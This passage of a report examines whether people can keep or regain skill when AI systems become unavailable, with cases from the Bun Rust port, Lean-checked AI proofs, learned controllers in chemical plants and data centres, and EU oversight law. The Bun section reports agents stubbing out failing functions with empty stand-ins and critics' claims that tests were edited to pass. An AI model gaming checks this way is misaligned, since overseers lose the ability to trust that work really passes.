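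Professional players also keep practising without the machine. Tournaments forbid computer help during play, so every serious game serves as periodic manual operation. Spectators want to watch people compete, so players can earn a living even though a cheap program would beat them. Few industries have customers who will pay for a person to do the task. If a company's staff stopped doing the work once an AI took over, the company might soon have nobody who could learn from the AI as well as grandmasters learn from chess programs.

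*AI Finds A Way* points out that models can now justify their actions in English. This could make teaching easier, but only if the explanation describes what actually makes the action work. Schut and colleagues warn that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, and that a really new concept may need a new word. They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. Operators could similarly replace one of the controller's actions with their own in a simulator and watch what the process does next. Even if this didn't teach them to run the plant as the controller does, it might show them which of its actions they could safely do without.

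## Software and proofs that no person wrote

A strong Go program beats people by finding better moves. AI systems can also outdo people by doing ordinary work in enormous quantities. In May 2026, AI agents supervised by one engineer translated half a million lines of code from one programming language into another in eleven days. A competent programmer can translate any one function, but no team could translate that much code in that time.

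### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in about a year using Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Many of Bun's crashes and leaks happened because the code released memory twice, too early or not at all. The compiler for Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

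In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he ported all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code, not counting comments, to Rust with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the port looking good.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. One copy translated a file, two more looked for faults with instructions to assume that the new code was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections.

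The first complete draft did not compile. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors in batches, then fixed failures in Bun's test suite until every test passed on all six supported platforms. Sumner merged the result on 14 May.

His own job was mostly to watch the process and change it when it went wrong. Within two minutes of the full run starting, the agents were interfering with each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. When he later asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed such a comment.

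### How many people it would have taken

An engineer who ported and tested 100 lines a day, 220 days a year, would take about 24 years to port all 535,496 lines. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate.

| Lines per engineer per day | Engineer-years | Engineers needed to finish in 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 974 |
| 100 | 24 | 487 |
| 200 | 12 | 243 |
| 811 | 3 | 60 |

The last row matches Sumner's estimate that three engineers who knew the code could have done the job in about a year. A rate of 811 lines a day would be very fast for new code, but it is more plausible for translation, because the design already exists and the tests reveal many of the errors. Still, rewrites often overrun, and Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an article in his newsletter for software engineers, that a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two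 years.

The right-hand column makes no allowance for days off or time spent coordinating with colleagues. Sixty engineers could not work that way, let alone 487. People therefore could not have matched the speed of the port, although a small team could probably have produced the same program eventually. Sumner says the team would never have spent a year on it, because they would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features. The AI work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

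### Who can check a million lines?

The port added 1,009,272 lines to the project. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for code review, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read them, nearly a year and a half of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code, but he relied mainly on the reviewing agents and on a test suite that makes more than a million checks on each of the three platforms he gives figures for.

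Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun team, was unconvinced. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asked why anyone should trust a million unreviewed lines of Rust because they passed a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code. A partial answer is that the tests only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, bugs included, which is easier than showing that it was correct. But tests can only compare behaviour that somebody thought to test.

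Sumner reports that the port caused 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects exceeded. Another came from an assertion that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig runs the code inside the assertion in every build, but the Rust version drops it from release builds, and the program needed a step inside this one. The error did not appear in debug builds, and a reviewer comparing the two versions could easily miss it.

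Critics also complained that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, according to *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from Techzine. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests, but that doesn't rule out edits. Anyone who accepts an AI's work because it passes the tests needs to know whether the AI could change those tests.

### Going back to the old version

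If the port had failed, users could have stayed on Bun 1.3.14, the last version written in Zig. It remained the latest stable release until Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August (Willison, 2026). This fallback is attractive because installing an old version takes almost no skill.

The old Zig version of Bun becomes less useful as the Rust version improves. By July, the Rust version was free of 128 bugs that were still present in 1.3.14. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) claims more than 2,900 fixes, but it covers everything since version 1.3.0, so some of those probably reached the Zig version too. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) adds another 166 in October. Old software also gets more dangerous as people discover security holes in it, so an unmaintained version of Bun is a safe state only for a while.

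Someone would have to keep maintaining the Zig code, and the Bun team did not plan to. OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust*, a Russian news report from May, said the project intended to remove the Zig code. One attempt to continue from that code is *Buz*, an independent project whose page describes it as early-stage and experimental. In July, it supported a single platform and did not yet pass the full test suite. The page warned of numerous known, unpatched vulnerabilities and advised against using Buz in production. Some of the test failures may come from Buz's own extensive changes, so they don't show that version 1.3.14 was in such a poor state.

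Buz also depends on AI. For now, contributors must use a language model, and the maintainers reject any change in which either OpenAI's Sol or Anthropic's Fable finds something to fix. They plan to drop the language model requirement for contributors once the tests pass and the code is cleaner.

AI probably wrote part of the last Zig version too. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who had used Bun for years, quotes Sumner as saying in August that most proposed changes to Bun now came from "Claude prompting Claude". Six months earlier, Sumner said, most had come from people prompting Claude. Piirainen also looked at one month of commits, the individual changes recorded in the project's history, and found that the project's main bot had made 15,800 and Sumner 790. Commits vary greatly in size, so these numbers don't give the share of code that AI wrote, but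 they suggest that people were still doing little of the routine work by hand.

Sumner did make human fallback easier by having the agents translate the code closely instead of redesigning it, so that anyone who understood the Zig version would understand the Rust one. The team plans to rewrite the code gradually in a more typical Rust style, and this advantage will fade unless people keep reading the code as it changes. OpenNET reported that Bun was also hiring engineers with more than five years' experience in Rust and in C or C++. If the AI became unavailable, such a team might keep a reduced service going by fixing security holes by hand and postponing new features.

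### When the model itself is unavailable

Fable was temporarily unavailable in the summer of 2026, when the US government imposed export controls. Gergely reports that it was unavailable when he met Sumner in San Francisco, but was available globally again by the time he published his article. The port was already complete. If the suspension had come halfway through, Sumner would have had several hundred thousand lines of Rust that did not compile, but users could have kept using the Zig version. A company that depended on Fable for urgent software repairs would have been much worse off.

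It could have switched to an older model from the same company or to a rival's model. The older model is easy to substitute, but a technical failure or a government order may make both it and the new one unavailable at the same time. A rival's model is less likely to fail at the same time, although export controls could apply to several companies.

The substitute might also not be good enough. Sumner called the port the "bleeding edge" of what was possible, and at first he did not expect even the new model to manage it. But most maintenance is much easier than porting a whole program. A team could check in advance whether the substitute is good enough by giving it bugs the team has already fixed and running the usual tests on its fixes. Bun's tests would suit this well because they do not depend on which model wrote the code or in what language.

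Gergely thinks a similar port would need money for the AI, an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. The money, the tests and the engineer's knowledge can all survive a change of model, but relying on AI may make such engineers harder to replace.

### What programmers learn while an AI writes the code

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment carried out at Anthropic and published in January 2026. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had to write two short programs with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

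Those who used the assistant scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without it. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill people would need most if they had to repair an AI's code. Those who used the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

How participants used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who left the coding or debugging to it typically averaged below 40 percent on the quiz, while those who asked it conceptual questions, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged 65 percent or more. Shen and Tamkin did not assign these styles of use, and each group had only a few people. More curious or capable programmers may have chosen to ask questions, and might have scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the work, so the experiment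 does not show the long-term effects of these habits.

AI help does not necessarily improve understanding of existing code either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants studied short pieces of code with or without an AI assistant, then took a quiz on the code without it. The assistant had no significant effect on their accuracy. The researchers also measured how quickly participants responded to a separate signal while they worked, since people react more slowly when their minds are busy. Reaction times were 11.2 percent longer with the assistant and remained longer during the quiz. Participants' own reports did not reflect the extra load, so a programmer might feel that an assistant makes supervision easier when it doesn't.

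Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this could undermine human oversight altogether. A supervisor must know the subject well enough to recognise a bad decision and follow the agent's work closely enough to step in. People acquire that knowledge by gathering evidence, weighing alternatives and solving problems, and agents give them fewer chances to do so. A person who uses agents from the start may never develop the skills that supervision requires, which is again the problem of never-skilling. Constant requests for approval also teach people to approve without looking. The paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

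This position paper draws on other people's studies, so it cannot establish how often the loss occurs or how severe it is. Its proposed remedies include designing interfaces that make users stop and think, rotating supervisors, and reserving work for them that preserves their knowledge of the subject.

A defender of coding agents could reply that supervisors don't need all the skills of the people they replace. Sumner designed a process in which tests and independent reviewers caught most of the errors, and he did not read every line. Software companies could train people to design such processes. The results of the better learners in Shen and Tamkin's study also suggest that people can use an assistant and still understand the work.

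But Bun already had tests, and Sumner had worked on the code for five years before he supervised the agents. The next supervisor might have neither advantage. Agents that review the code may also miss the same faults as the agent that wrote it if they are based on the same model. The reply is strongest for work that comes with a good independent test, and weakest for a new program that has no tests yet.

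Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that an organisation that withdraws an AI system does not automatically recover the human ability the system displaced, because skilled staff may have left and those who remain may have lost confidence in their judgement. He bases this on earlier research into automation. One of his examples is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, but he acknowledges that no verified account shows what happened to recruiters' judgement afterwards.

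### Confirming a proof nobody could have found

Mathematics offers the clearest separation between checking a result and producing one. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm them in a few minutes.

Proofs are usually harder to check than multiplications, because a long argument may contain a subtle gap. OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A proof checker such as Lean, a widely used programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, can do much of that work. A small program at Lean's core accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms,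 definitions and earlier results. The proof can come from a person or an AI, and nobody needs to understand how its author thought of it.

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, including solutions to two problems in graph theory posed by Paul Erdős. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten problems had been unsolved for at least ten years. OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs containing no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the mathematical arguments, while staff helped write the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean. In October the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs.

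Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. Take the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many prime numbers *p* have another prime at *p* + 2. A correct formal version is:

For every number *n*, there is a *p* such that *p* > *n*, and *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.

Now suppose someone writes this instead:

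For every number *n*, there is a *p* such that, if *p* > *n*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.

The second statement is trivially true. If *p* equals *n*, the condition *p* > *n* is false, so the "if" sentence is automatically true. Lean would accept a very short proof of the statement, although the proof would establish nothing about twin primes.

The definitions a statement uses can also be wrong, and checking them takes someone who knows the field. An author can also add an unproved assumption as a new axiom, so a proof without "sorry" may still be incomplete. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which makes this easy to detect.

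Checking the statement and its definitions is usually far less work than checking a long proof. But Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* points out that experts also need to compare the code with the informal argument and judge the relevance of each result. If the manuscript and the Lean proof differ, the theorem may be true even though the argument people read is wrong. A manuscript with no Lean proof needs traditional expert review before anyone can rely on it.

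### Why a checked result does not supply the next one

If Astra disappeared, mathematicians would keep every theorem it had proved, and they could recheck the proofs and build on them. But Lean only checks proofs that someone submits, so they could not learn from it how to solve the next problem.

Trying possible proofs until Lean accepted one would also be impractical. A proof with 50 steps and only ten choices at each would have 10⁵⁰ combinations. A computer that tested a billion a second would need about 10⁴¹ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Mathematicians and AI systems succeed because they have a good sense of which few possibilities to try.

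People might gain some of that sense by studying the AI's proofs, as the grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's moves. But a finished proof usually leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them. Willison (2026) also noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Without that number, mathematicians can't tell how often the same methods would work on a new problem.

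In pure mathematics, this dependence on AI is usually tolerable, because a problem that has been open for decades can stay open a little longer and a correct theorem stays correct. The dependence is riskier in software. If someone discovers a security hole in Bun while the model is unavailable, the test suite can help confirm that a repair works but can't produce one, and attackers may exploit the hole before the model is available again.

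## Chemical plants and data centres run by learned controllers

A chemical process needs constant control, so if its AI stops, a person or another system has to take over at once. Programs written by a coding model, by contrast, keep running unchanged when the model becomes unavailable.

Learned controllers already run parts of some chemical plants and data centres. These processes change over minutes rather than milliseconds, and people used to run them or write the rules that controlled them. Human fallback should therefore be easier here than with a fusion plasma. However, the AI may have moved the equipment into conditions in which no person has ever run it.

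### Two valves at Yokkaichi

A plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The column uses waste heat and steam to boil the liquid. If the liquid level swings, the product may be impure, and too much steam wastes money. Rain or snow can suddenly cool the equipment and disrupt the process.

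Engineers had tried and failed to automate two valves that regulate the waste heat, so operators set them by hand around the clock. Conventional controllers ran other parts of the column and still do. In *YOKOGAWAのAI技術と省エネルギー*, a presentation on the project, Kobuchi (2025) stresses that the AI works alongside those controllers.

In 2020 the control-systems company Yokogawa and the plant's owner, JSR, began preparing an AI to run the two valves. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and used it to train the controller by reinforcement learning. They checked the controller against past operating data, including how it behaved when problems occurred, and then against live data. The engineers also asked veteran operators if they were satisfied with the controller's instructions. At this stage, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is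 now routine*, the operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves.

The AI then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, while people only monitored it. The plant kept its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, as well as its emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. The safety systems can stop a dangerous process without the AI, but they can't keep the plant producing butadiene.

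JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April. After the controller had run for almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption and reported that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control. This figure comes from the companies involved and covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. The companies also said that the same AI model could remain in use after a maintenance shutdown, but according to the later case study, a revised version replaced it after a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. The difference matters for judging how robust the controller is, because maintenance can change how a plant responds.

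The case study describes the AI as a routine part of operations. Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated controllers of the same kind at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they run the unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports 10 to 15 percent lower steam use and far less manual intervention, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. In the announcement, Yokogawa says that the existing safety functions remain but does not explain how operators would take back control of several linked sections at once.

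At Yokkaichi, staff said that if things went wrong they could stop the AI and go back to normal operation, which for these two valves meant having a person control them. That was a strong fallback in 2022, because the operators had been doing the job until the day before the test. More than four years have passed, and ENEOS Materials has named the retirement of experienced staff as a problem for the industry. Some of the current operators may be out of practice, and any who arrived after the AI may never have held the level steady through a sudden downpour.

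### Google's cooling system and its older rules

Google's data centres had a different fallback. In 2016 Google and DeepMind introduced an AI that recommended cooling settings for operators to apply. The operators learned practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that following the recommendations took too much effort. By 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly.

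*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The chosen action then went from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits.

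If the AI broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time. In both cases, ordinary rules could run the cooling, so nobody had to adjust pumps by hand. These rules resemble the backup controller in the Simplex architecture, although Gamble and Gao do not claim to have proved that the rules could recover from every condition.

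The reported energy saving grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent in nine months. Google deliberately restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used and planned to widen the range later. The restriction probably made fallback easier too, because a controller that stays near familiar conditions leaves a smaller change to make when it is switched off.

It is unclear how Google divides control between people and software today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the system in the present tense but gives the savings from 2016. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says that AI is increasingly common in data-centre cooling and that the reported savings are not always comparable. The type of AI is also uncertain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public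 primary source. The system was still a learned controller, because it relied on neural networks trained on plant data.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related experiment, which tested an AI on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building for three months each. The AI set temperatures, flows and the number of machines in use. Every five minutes, it used ten neural networks to predict the results of up to 100,000 combinations of settings.

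The AI allowed for disagreement among the networks. If their average prediction for a sensor was μ and the standard deviation of their predictions was σ, a combination stayed in the running only if

μ + σ ≤ *u*,

where *u* was the upper limit for that sensor. Suppose the limit is 45°F (about 7°C) and the average prediction is 44.2°F. With a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees the combination passes, but with 1 degree it fails.

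Such checks help only if the predictions are sound. Early versions of the networks mostly ignored the settings and predicted from the state of the plant alone. The engineers caught this by testing a few dozen relationships that cooling experts already knew, such as that running two chillers (the machines that cool the water) when demand is low uses more energy than running one. The experts knew enough to check the predictions, although they could not have chosen the best of 100,000 combinations themselves.

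### An operating point that no person has held

An operating point is the combination of temperatures, flows, levels and settings at which a plant runs. An operator who knows every valve may still never have run the plant at the operating point the AI has found.

The Yokkaichi staff said that a person cannot operate the two valves at the same time and that the AI sometimes moves them in ways no human would think of. At Google, an operator was surprised to see the AI use winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which saved energy.

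Luo and colleagues describe a setting that looked wrong but was right. The water leaving the cooling plant was not allowed to exceed 45°F at the main sensor. One chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the main one, so when the chiller's target was 45°F, the main sensor showed 43°F, which was colder than necessary. The AI therefore set the target to 47°F and got water at exactly 45°F. An operator who took over and saw the 47°F target might think the AI had broken the limit.

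Changing the target back to 45°F would only waste energy here. But if the chiller's sensor had drifted the other way and read two degrees too low, the AI would have set the target to 43°F to get water at 45°F. An operator who then restored the usual 45°F target would get water at 47°F, over the limit. If the drift happened while the AI was in charge, operators might not know about it until one of them took over. Bainbridge had warned about hidden faults of this kind.

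### Handing the plant back

The operators first have to stop the AI from making things worse. They can freeze its last settings, which keeps the plant steady while they examine it if conditions are not changing. Freezing is riskier if the AI was in the middle of a correction or if the weather changes. Even maintenance can make a frozen setting wrong. If a chiller's sensor has been reading too high and a technician recalibrates it while the target is still 47°F, the water warms to 47°F.

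The alternative is to keep the AI running with tighter limits and smaller adjustments, so that it can still respond to disturbances. This makes sense if the AI has merely become less accurate. If someone may have tampered with it, the operators have to disconnect it.

Next, the operators need to confirm the plant's state from instruments that do not depend on the AI. They should compare sensors with each other and check which commands the equipment has carried out, because the AI may have stopped partway through a sequence and left them as unsure of the valve positions as the Fukushima crew were.

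The operator then moves the plant to a familiar operating point. In an invented example, a column needs 100 units of heat to keep its liquid level steady. Operators used to supply 40 units of waste heat and 60 of steam. The AI uses 64 units of waste heat and 36 of steam, which saves 40 percent of the steam. Both combinations add up to 100, so the column is steady at either point. But if the operator cuts the waste heat to 40 first, the column gets only 76 units and liquid builds up. If he raises the steam to 60 first, the column gets 124 units and the level falls.

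A safer route is to add four units of steam, remove four of waste heat, wait for the level to settle, and repeat this five more times. If the column takes 20 minutes to settle after each step, the move takes two hours. A rainstorm during that time would change how much heat the column needs, so the operator would have to correct for the weather while continuing the move.

Operators may have years of practice at holding the old operating point but none at this move, because the plant was never at the new point before the AI ran it. They could rehearse it on the simulator used to train the AI, but not every site has one. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their cooling plants and trained the AI on data from the real equipment.

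To avoid an unfamiliar move, an AI that still works can bring the plant back to the old operating point before people take over. This suits a planned withdrawal, but a drill that always starts this way would leave out the hardest part of an emergency. Operators could also shut the plant down and restart it by the usual procedure. This loses production, and startup has its own hazards, but operators will have practised the procedure.

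Finally, the plant has to keep running at lower efficiency. If the AI cut consumption by a fraction *s*, going back to people or rules raises it by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*), assuming they perform as well as they did before.

| Where | Reported saving with AI | Extra use after going back |
|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column, steam for level control | 40% | 67% |
| Google data centres, cooling energy (2018) | about 30% | about 43% |
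| Mixed-use building, cooling energy | 13% | 15% |
| University campus, cooling energy | 9% | 10% |

The owner has to keep enough spare capacity to return to the old operating point. That point may no longer be available if a plant has removed a boiler because it needs less steam under AI control, or if a data centre has used the saved power for new servers. The crew would then have to reduce output as well.

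### A proposal to run for 72 hours without AI

One AI safety proposal, which uses petrochemical plants as its main example, would have institutions demonstrate that they can operate for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. A written procedure for human fallback would not be enough.

The plant would define in advance when to stop relying on the AI. The triggers would include corrupted sensor data, unstable control actions, a confirmed leak and pressure approaching the level that causes an automatic shutdown. Operators could also intervene if something seemed wrong, as could security staff if they suspected an intrusion. Any of these triggers would limit the AI to giving advice or turn it off.

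Console operators could make that decision without waiting for an AI team. Shift supervisors would decide how long the AI stays off and when to shut the unit down. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision.

The plant would also set a target time for reaching stable manual control, such as 30 minutes, and test it in simulations or controlled drills. Staff would need to know in advance which displays, alarms and documents remain available when the AI is off. Before the AI returned to control, engineers would find the cause of the failure and check the data and models. The AI would then only give advice for a while, and people would run the unit by hand and compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

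The rule about authority addresses a real problem. During the 35-day test at Yokkaichi, operators who were nervous about the AI's valve movements phoned a member of staff several times to ask whether they could stop it. Nothing suggests that the AI was doing anything wrong. But in a real failure, an operator who has to ask permission loses time, and the colleague may not answer.

Bringing the AI back in advisory mode is also practical, since Yokkaichi introduced its controller in much the same way. But an operator who types in whatever the AI suggests gets little practice at judging the process. It would be better to have operators choose a setting before they see the AI's. Google's experience suggests that people will soon tire of this, so it is more realistic as a temporary stage than as a permanent arrangement.

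The triggers for turning off the AI need more thought. If the pressure is already close to the shutdown limit, turning off the AI leaves an out-of-practice operator with an unstable plant and little time to stabilise it. It may be safer to switch straight to a rule-based controller or let the emergency system shut the unit down.

Seventy-two hours is a reasonable though arbitrary length for a test. It covers six 12-hour shifts, so it would test handovers and fatigue as well as the best operator's skill. But the outside temperature at Yokkaichi varies by about 40°C over the year, so a test over three mild spring days would not show that the crews could manage a winter storm.

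The proposal includes an invented example of a drill in which a plant turns off the AI on a distillation column after three years of use. Participants expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, then realise that it could take much longer. One junior operator has never run the column without the AI. The example illustrates what a drill might uncover and is not evidence of how long real crews take.

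### Real periods with the AI off

There is little public evidence, even from 2025 and 2026, of industrial drills with the AI switched off. Yokogawa's accounts mention planned responses to AI malfunction but do not report a rehearsal. The proposal cites AI-themed cybersecurity exercises as a precedent, but these are often tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an emergency without operating anything. The doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial did work without their AI, but they did so for research, and on a task they could already do unaided.

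The cooling experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closest. To compare the AI fairly with the ordinary rules, they alternated control between the two every day, so each plant moved back from the AI's operating point dozens of times. They left out the two hours of data after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results.

This was good evidence that the rules could take over routinely, but it does not show how well an operator would have done. The handovers were scheduled, so they did not test a takeover after a sudden failure. Rules don't lose skill without practice as people do, though they can become outdated as equipment changes. Engineers improved the rules to prepare for the experiment, so introducing the AI strengthened its own fallback. Other owners could do the same cheaply.

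### When there is no manual version

The 72-hour test applies only where people can run the process manually. No one could do that for the full process at the plant imagined at the beginning of this report, where an AI adjusts several hundred valves and pumps many times a second, so a target time for stable manual control would be meaningless. A drill there could measure only shutdown, reduced service or an older method of control.

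In a shutdown drill, the owner can time how long the plant takes to reach a safe state and check that it stays there. Such a drill would be enough for many chemical units. A data centre is harder because its servers overheat if the cooling stops. The crew would have to move the computing work elsewhere or turn the servers off, so the drill would have to include the people who depend on those servers.

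A reduced-service drill would measure how much output the crew can sustain, for how long, and with how many errors. A plant might manage 50 percent of normal output for three days but run out of rested staff on the fourth. If the fallback relies on older control rules, the drill should test whether they still suit the current equipment and whether anyone remembers how to maintain them.

Owners would need to report safe shutdown and continued operation separately. Otherwise, an owner could claim that a plant survived 72 hours without AI when it was safely shut down the whole time. That result would be fine for a factory with full warehouses but unacceptable for a hospital's power supply. Legal duties of human oversight could be ambiguous in the same way if they do not specify what people must be able to keep running.

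### What a drill costs

A reader of the proposal asked for a cost-benefit analysis of each additional AI-off drill in different sectors. The request is fair because each one reduces production and may teach the crew less than the one before. The author agreed that the analysis would be a useful next step and thought the answer would probably vary quite a bit by sector, but gave no estimate.

The Yokkaichi figures allow a rough estimate for energy. Going back to manual control would raise the steam used for level control by 67 percent, so three days of it a year would add about 0.5 percent to the annual steam use for that task. Impure butadiene would probably be a bigger loss, since a few hours of it could outweigh the extra steam. In a plant with no manual version of the task, three days at half output would lose a day and a half of production, or 0.4 percent of the annual output.

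Owners can reduce the cost of practice by scheduling it just before periodic maintenance, when a chemical plant is about to lose production anyway. The crew could turn off the AI, take the plant back to its old operating point by hand and then shut it down. They would practise this unfamiliar move only as often as the plant stops for maintenance.

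## Laws and models for keeping human skill in reserve

The EU's AI Act requires competent human oversight of some AI systems but does not specify how much human skill is enough. Three economics papers from 2026 offer ways to calculate that amount, decide which workers should have the skill, and show outsiders that it exists. All three start with people who already have some skill.

### What the EU AI Act requires

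The Act's oversight duties cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI used in hiring or as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene, or to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

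The Act is weaker on backup plans, which are one option among several. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers may make a system robust through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

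None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Being able to stop a system and being able to do its work

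A company can meet the duty to stop a system even if nobody there could do the system's work. For example, if an AI sets the pumps and valves in a city's water network, a button that freezes them in safe positions may satisfy Article 14. But people keep using water, and by evening someone has to change the settings. Articles 14, 15 and 26 do not require the company to employ anyone who could run the network, even at reduced pressure, though other laws or the company's contracts might.

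The Act comes closest to requiring human work in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule is workable because people can compare two faces unaided, but they could not confirm the voltages that a learned controller sends to the coils of a fusion machine.

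Overseers also need enough checking skill to know when to override a system. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify their competence for periods when part of the AI is unavailable. US rules for reactor operators, by contrast, specify shifts and tests. Gan and Gan propose first identifying the errors that people must be able to catch, then determining the skill they need to catch them.

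### A model of checking skill

Gan and Gan imagine an organisation whose staff use an automatic checker to help them look for a particular kind of error, such as a flaw in a software update. The checker sometimes fails, and the staff then have to find the errors without it.

The model comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a faint signal from noise. Faulty work looks more suspicious to reviewers on average, but some good work looks suspicious too. *d*′ is the difference between the average suspiciousness of faulty work and that of good work, measured in standard deviations. Reviewers reject whatever looks more suspicious than some cutoff. They could catch every error by rejecting everything, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms.

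Gan and Gan set false alarms at 5 percent of good work, which puts the cutoff 1.645 standard deviations above the average for good work. The share of errors caught is then

detection = Φ(*d*′ − 1.645),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Independent sources of evidence add up in the square of *d*′:

*d*′² = *B* + *K* + *G*.

Here *B* is what people without special training can see, *K* is the staff's trained skill, and *G* is what the checker contributes. In Gan and Gan's illustration, *B* is 0.25, so untrained people working alone would catch about 13 percent of errors.

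Because the model has diminishing returns, a better checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker works. Suppose training raises *K* from 2 to 3. With a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), detection rises from 68.3 to 75.8 percent. With a strong one (*G* = 16), it rises from 99.57 to 99.70 percent, which may not be worth the cost of the training. If the checker has failed (*G* = 0), the same training raises detection from 44 to 56 percent.

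The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for, weighing their cost against the harm from missed errors now and later. The table shows its choice with each of three checkers after a long period without a failure.

| Checker | *G* | Skill kept (*K*) | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
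| Intermediate | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation keeps no routine practice and only a little training. When the checker fails, *d*′² drops from 16.73 to 0.73 and the staff miss almost four in five errors. They then rebuild their skill, closing most of the gap within ten periods.

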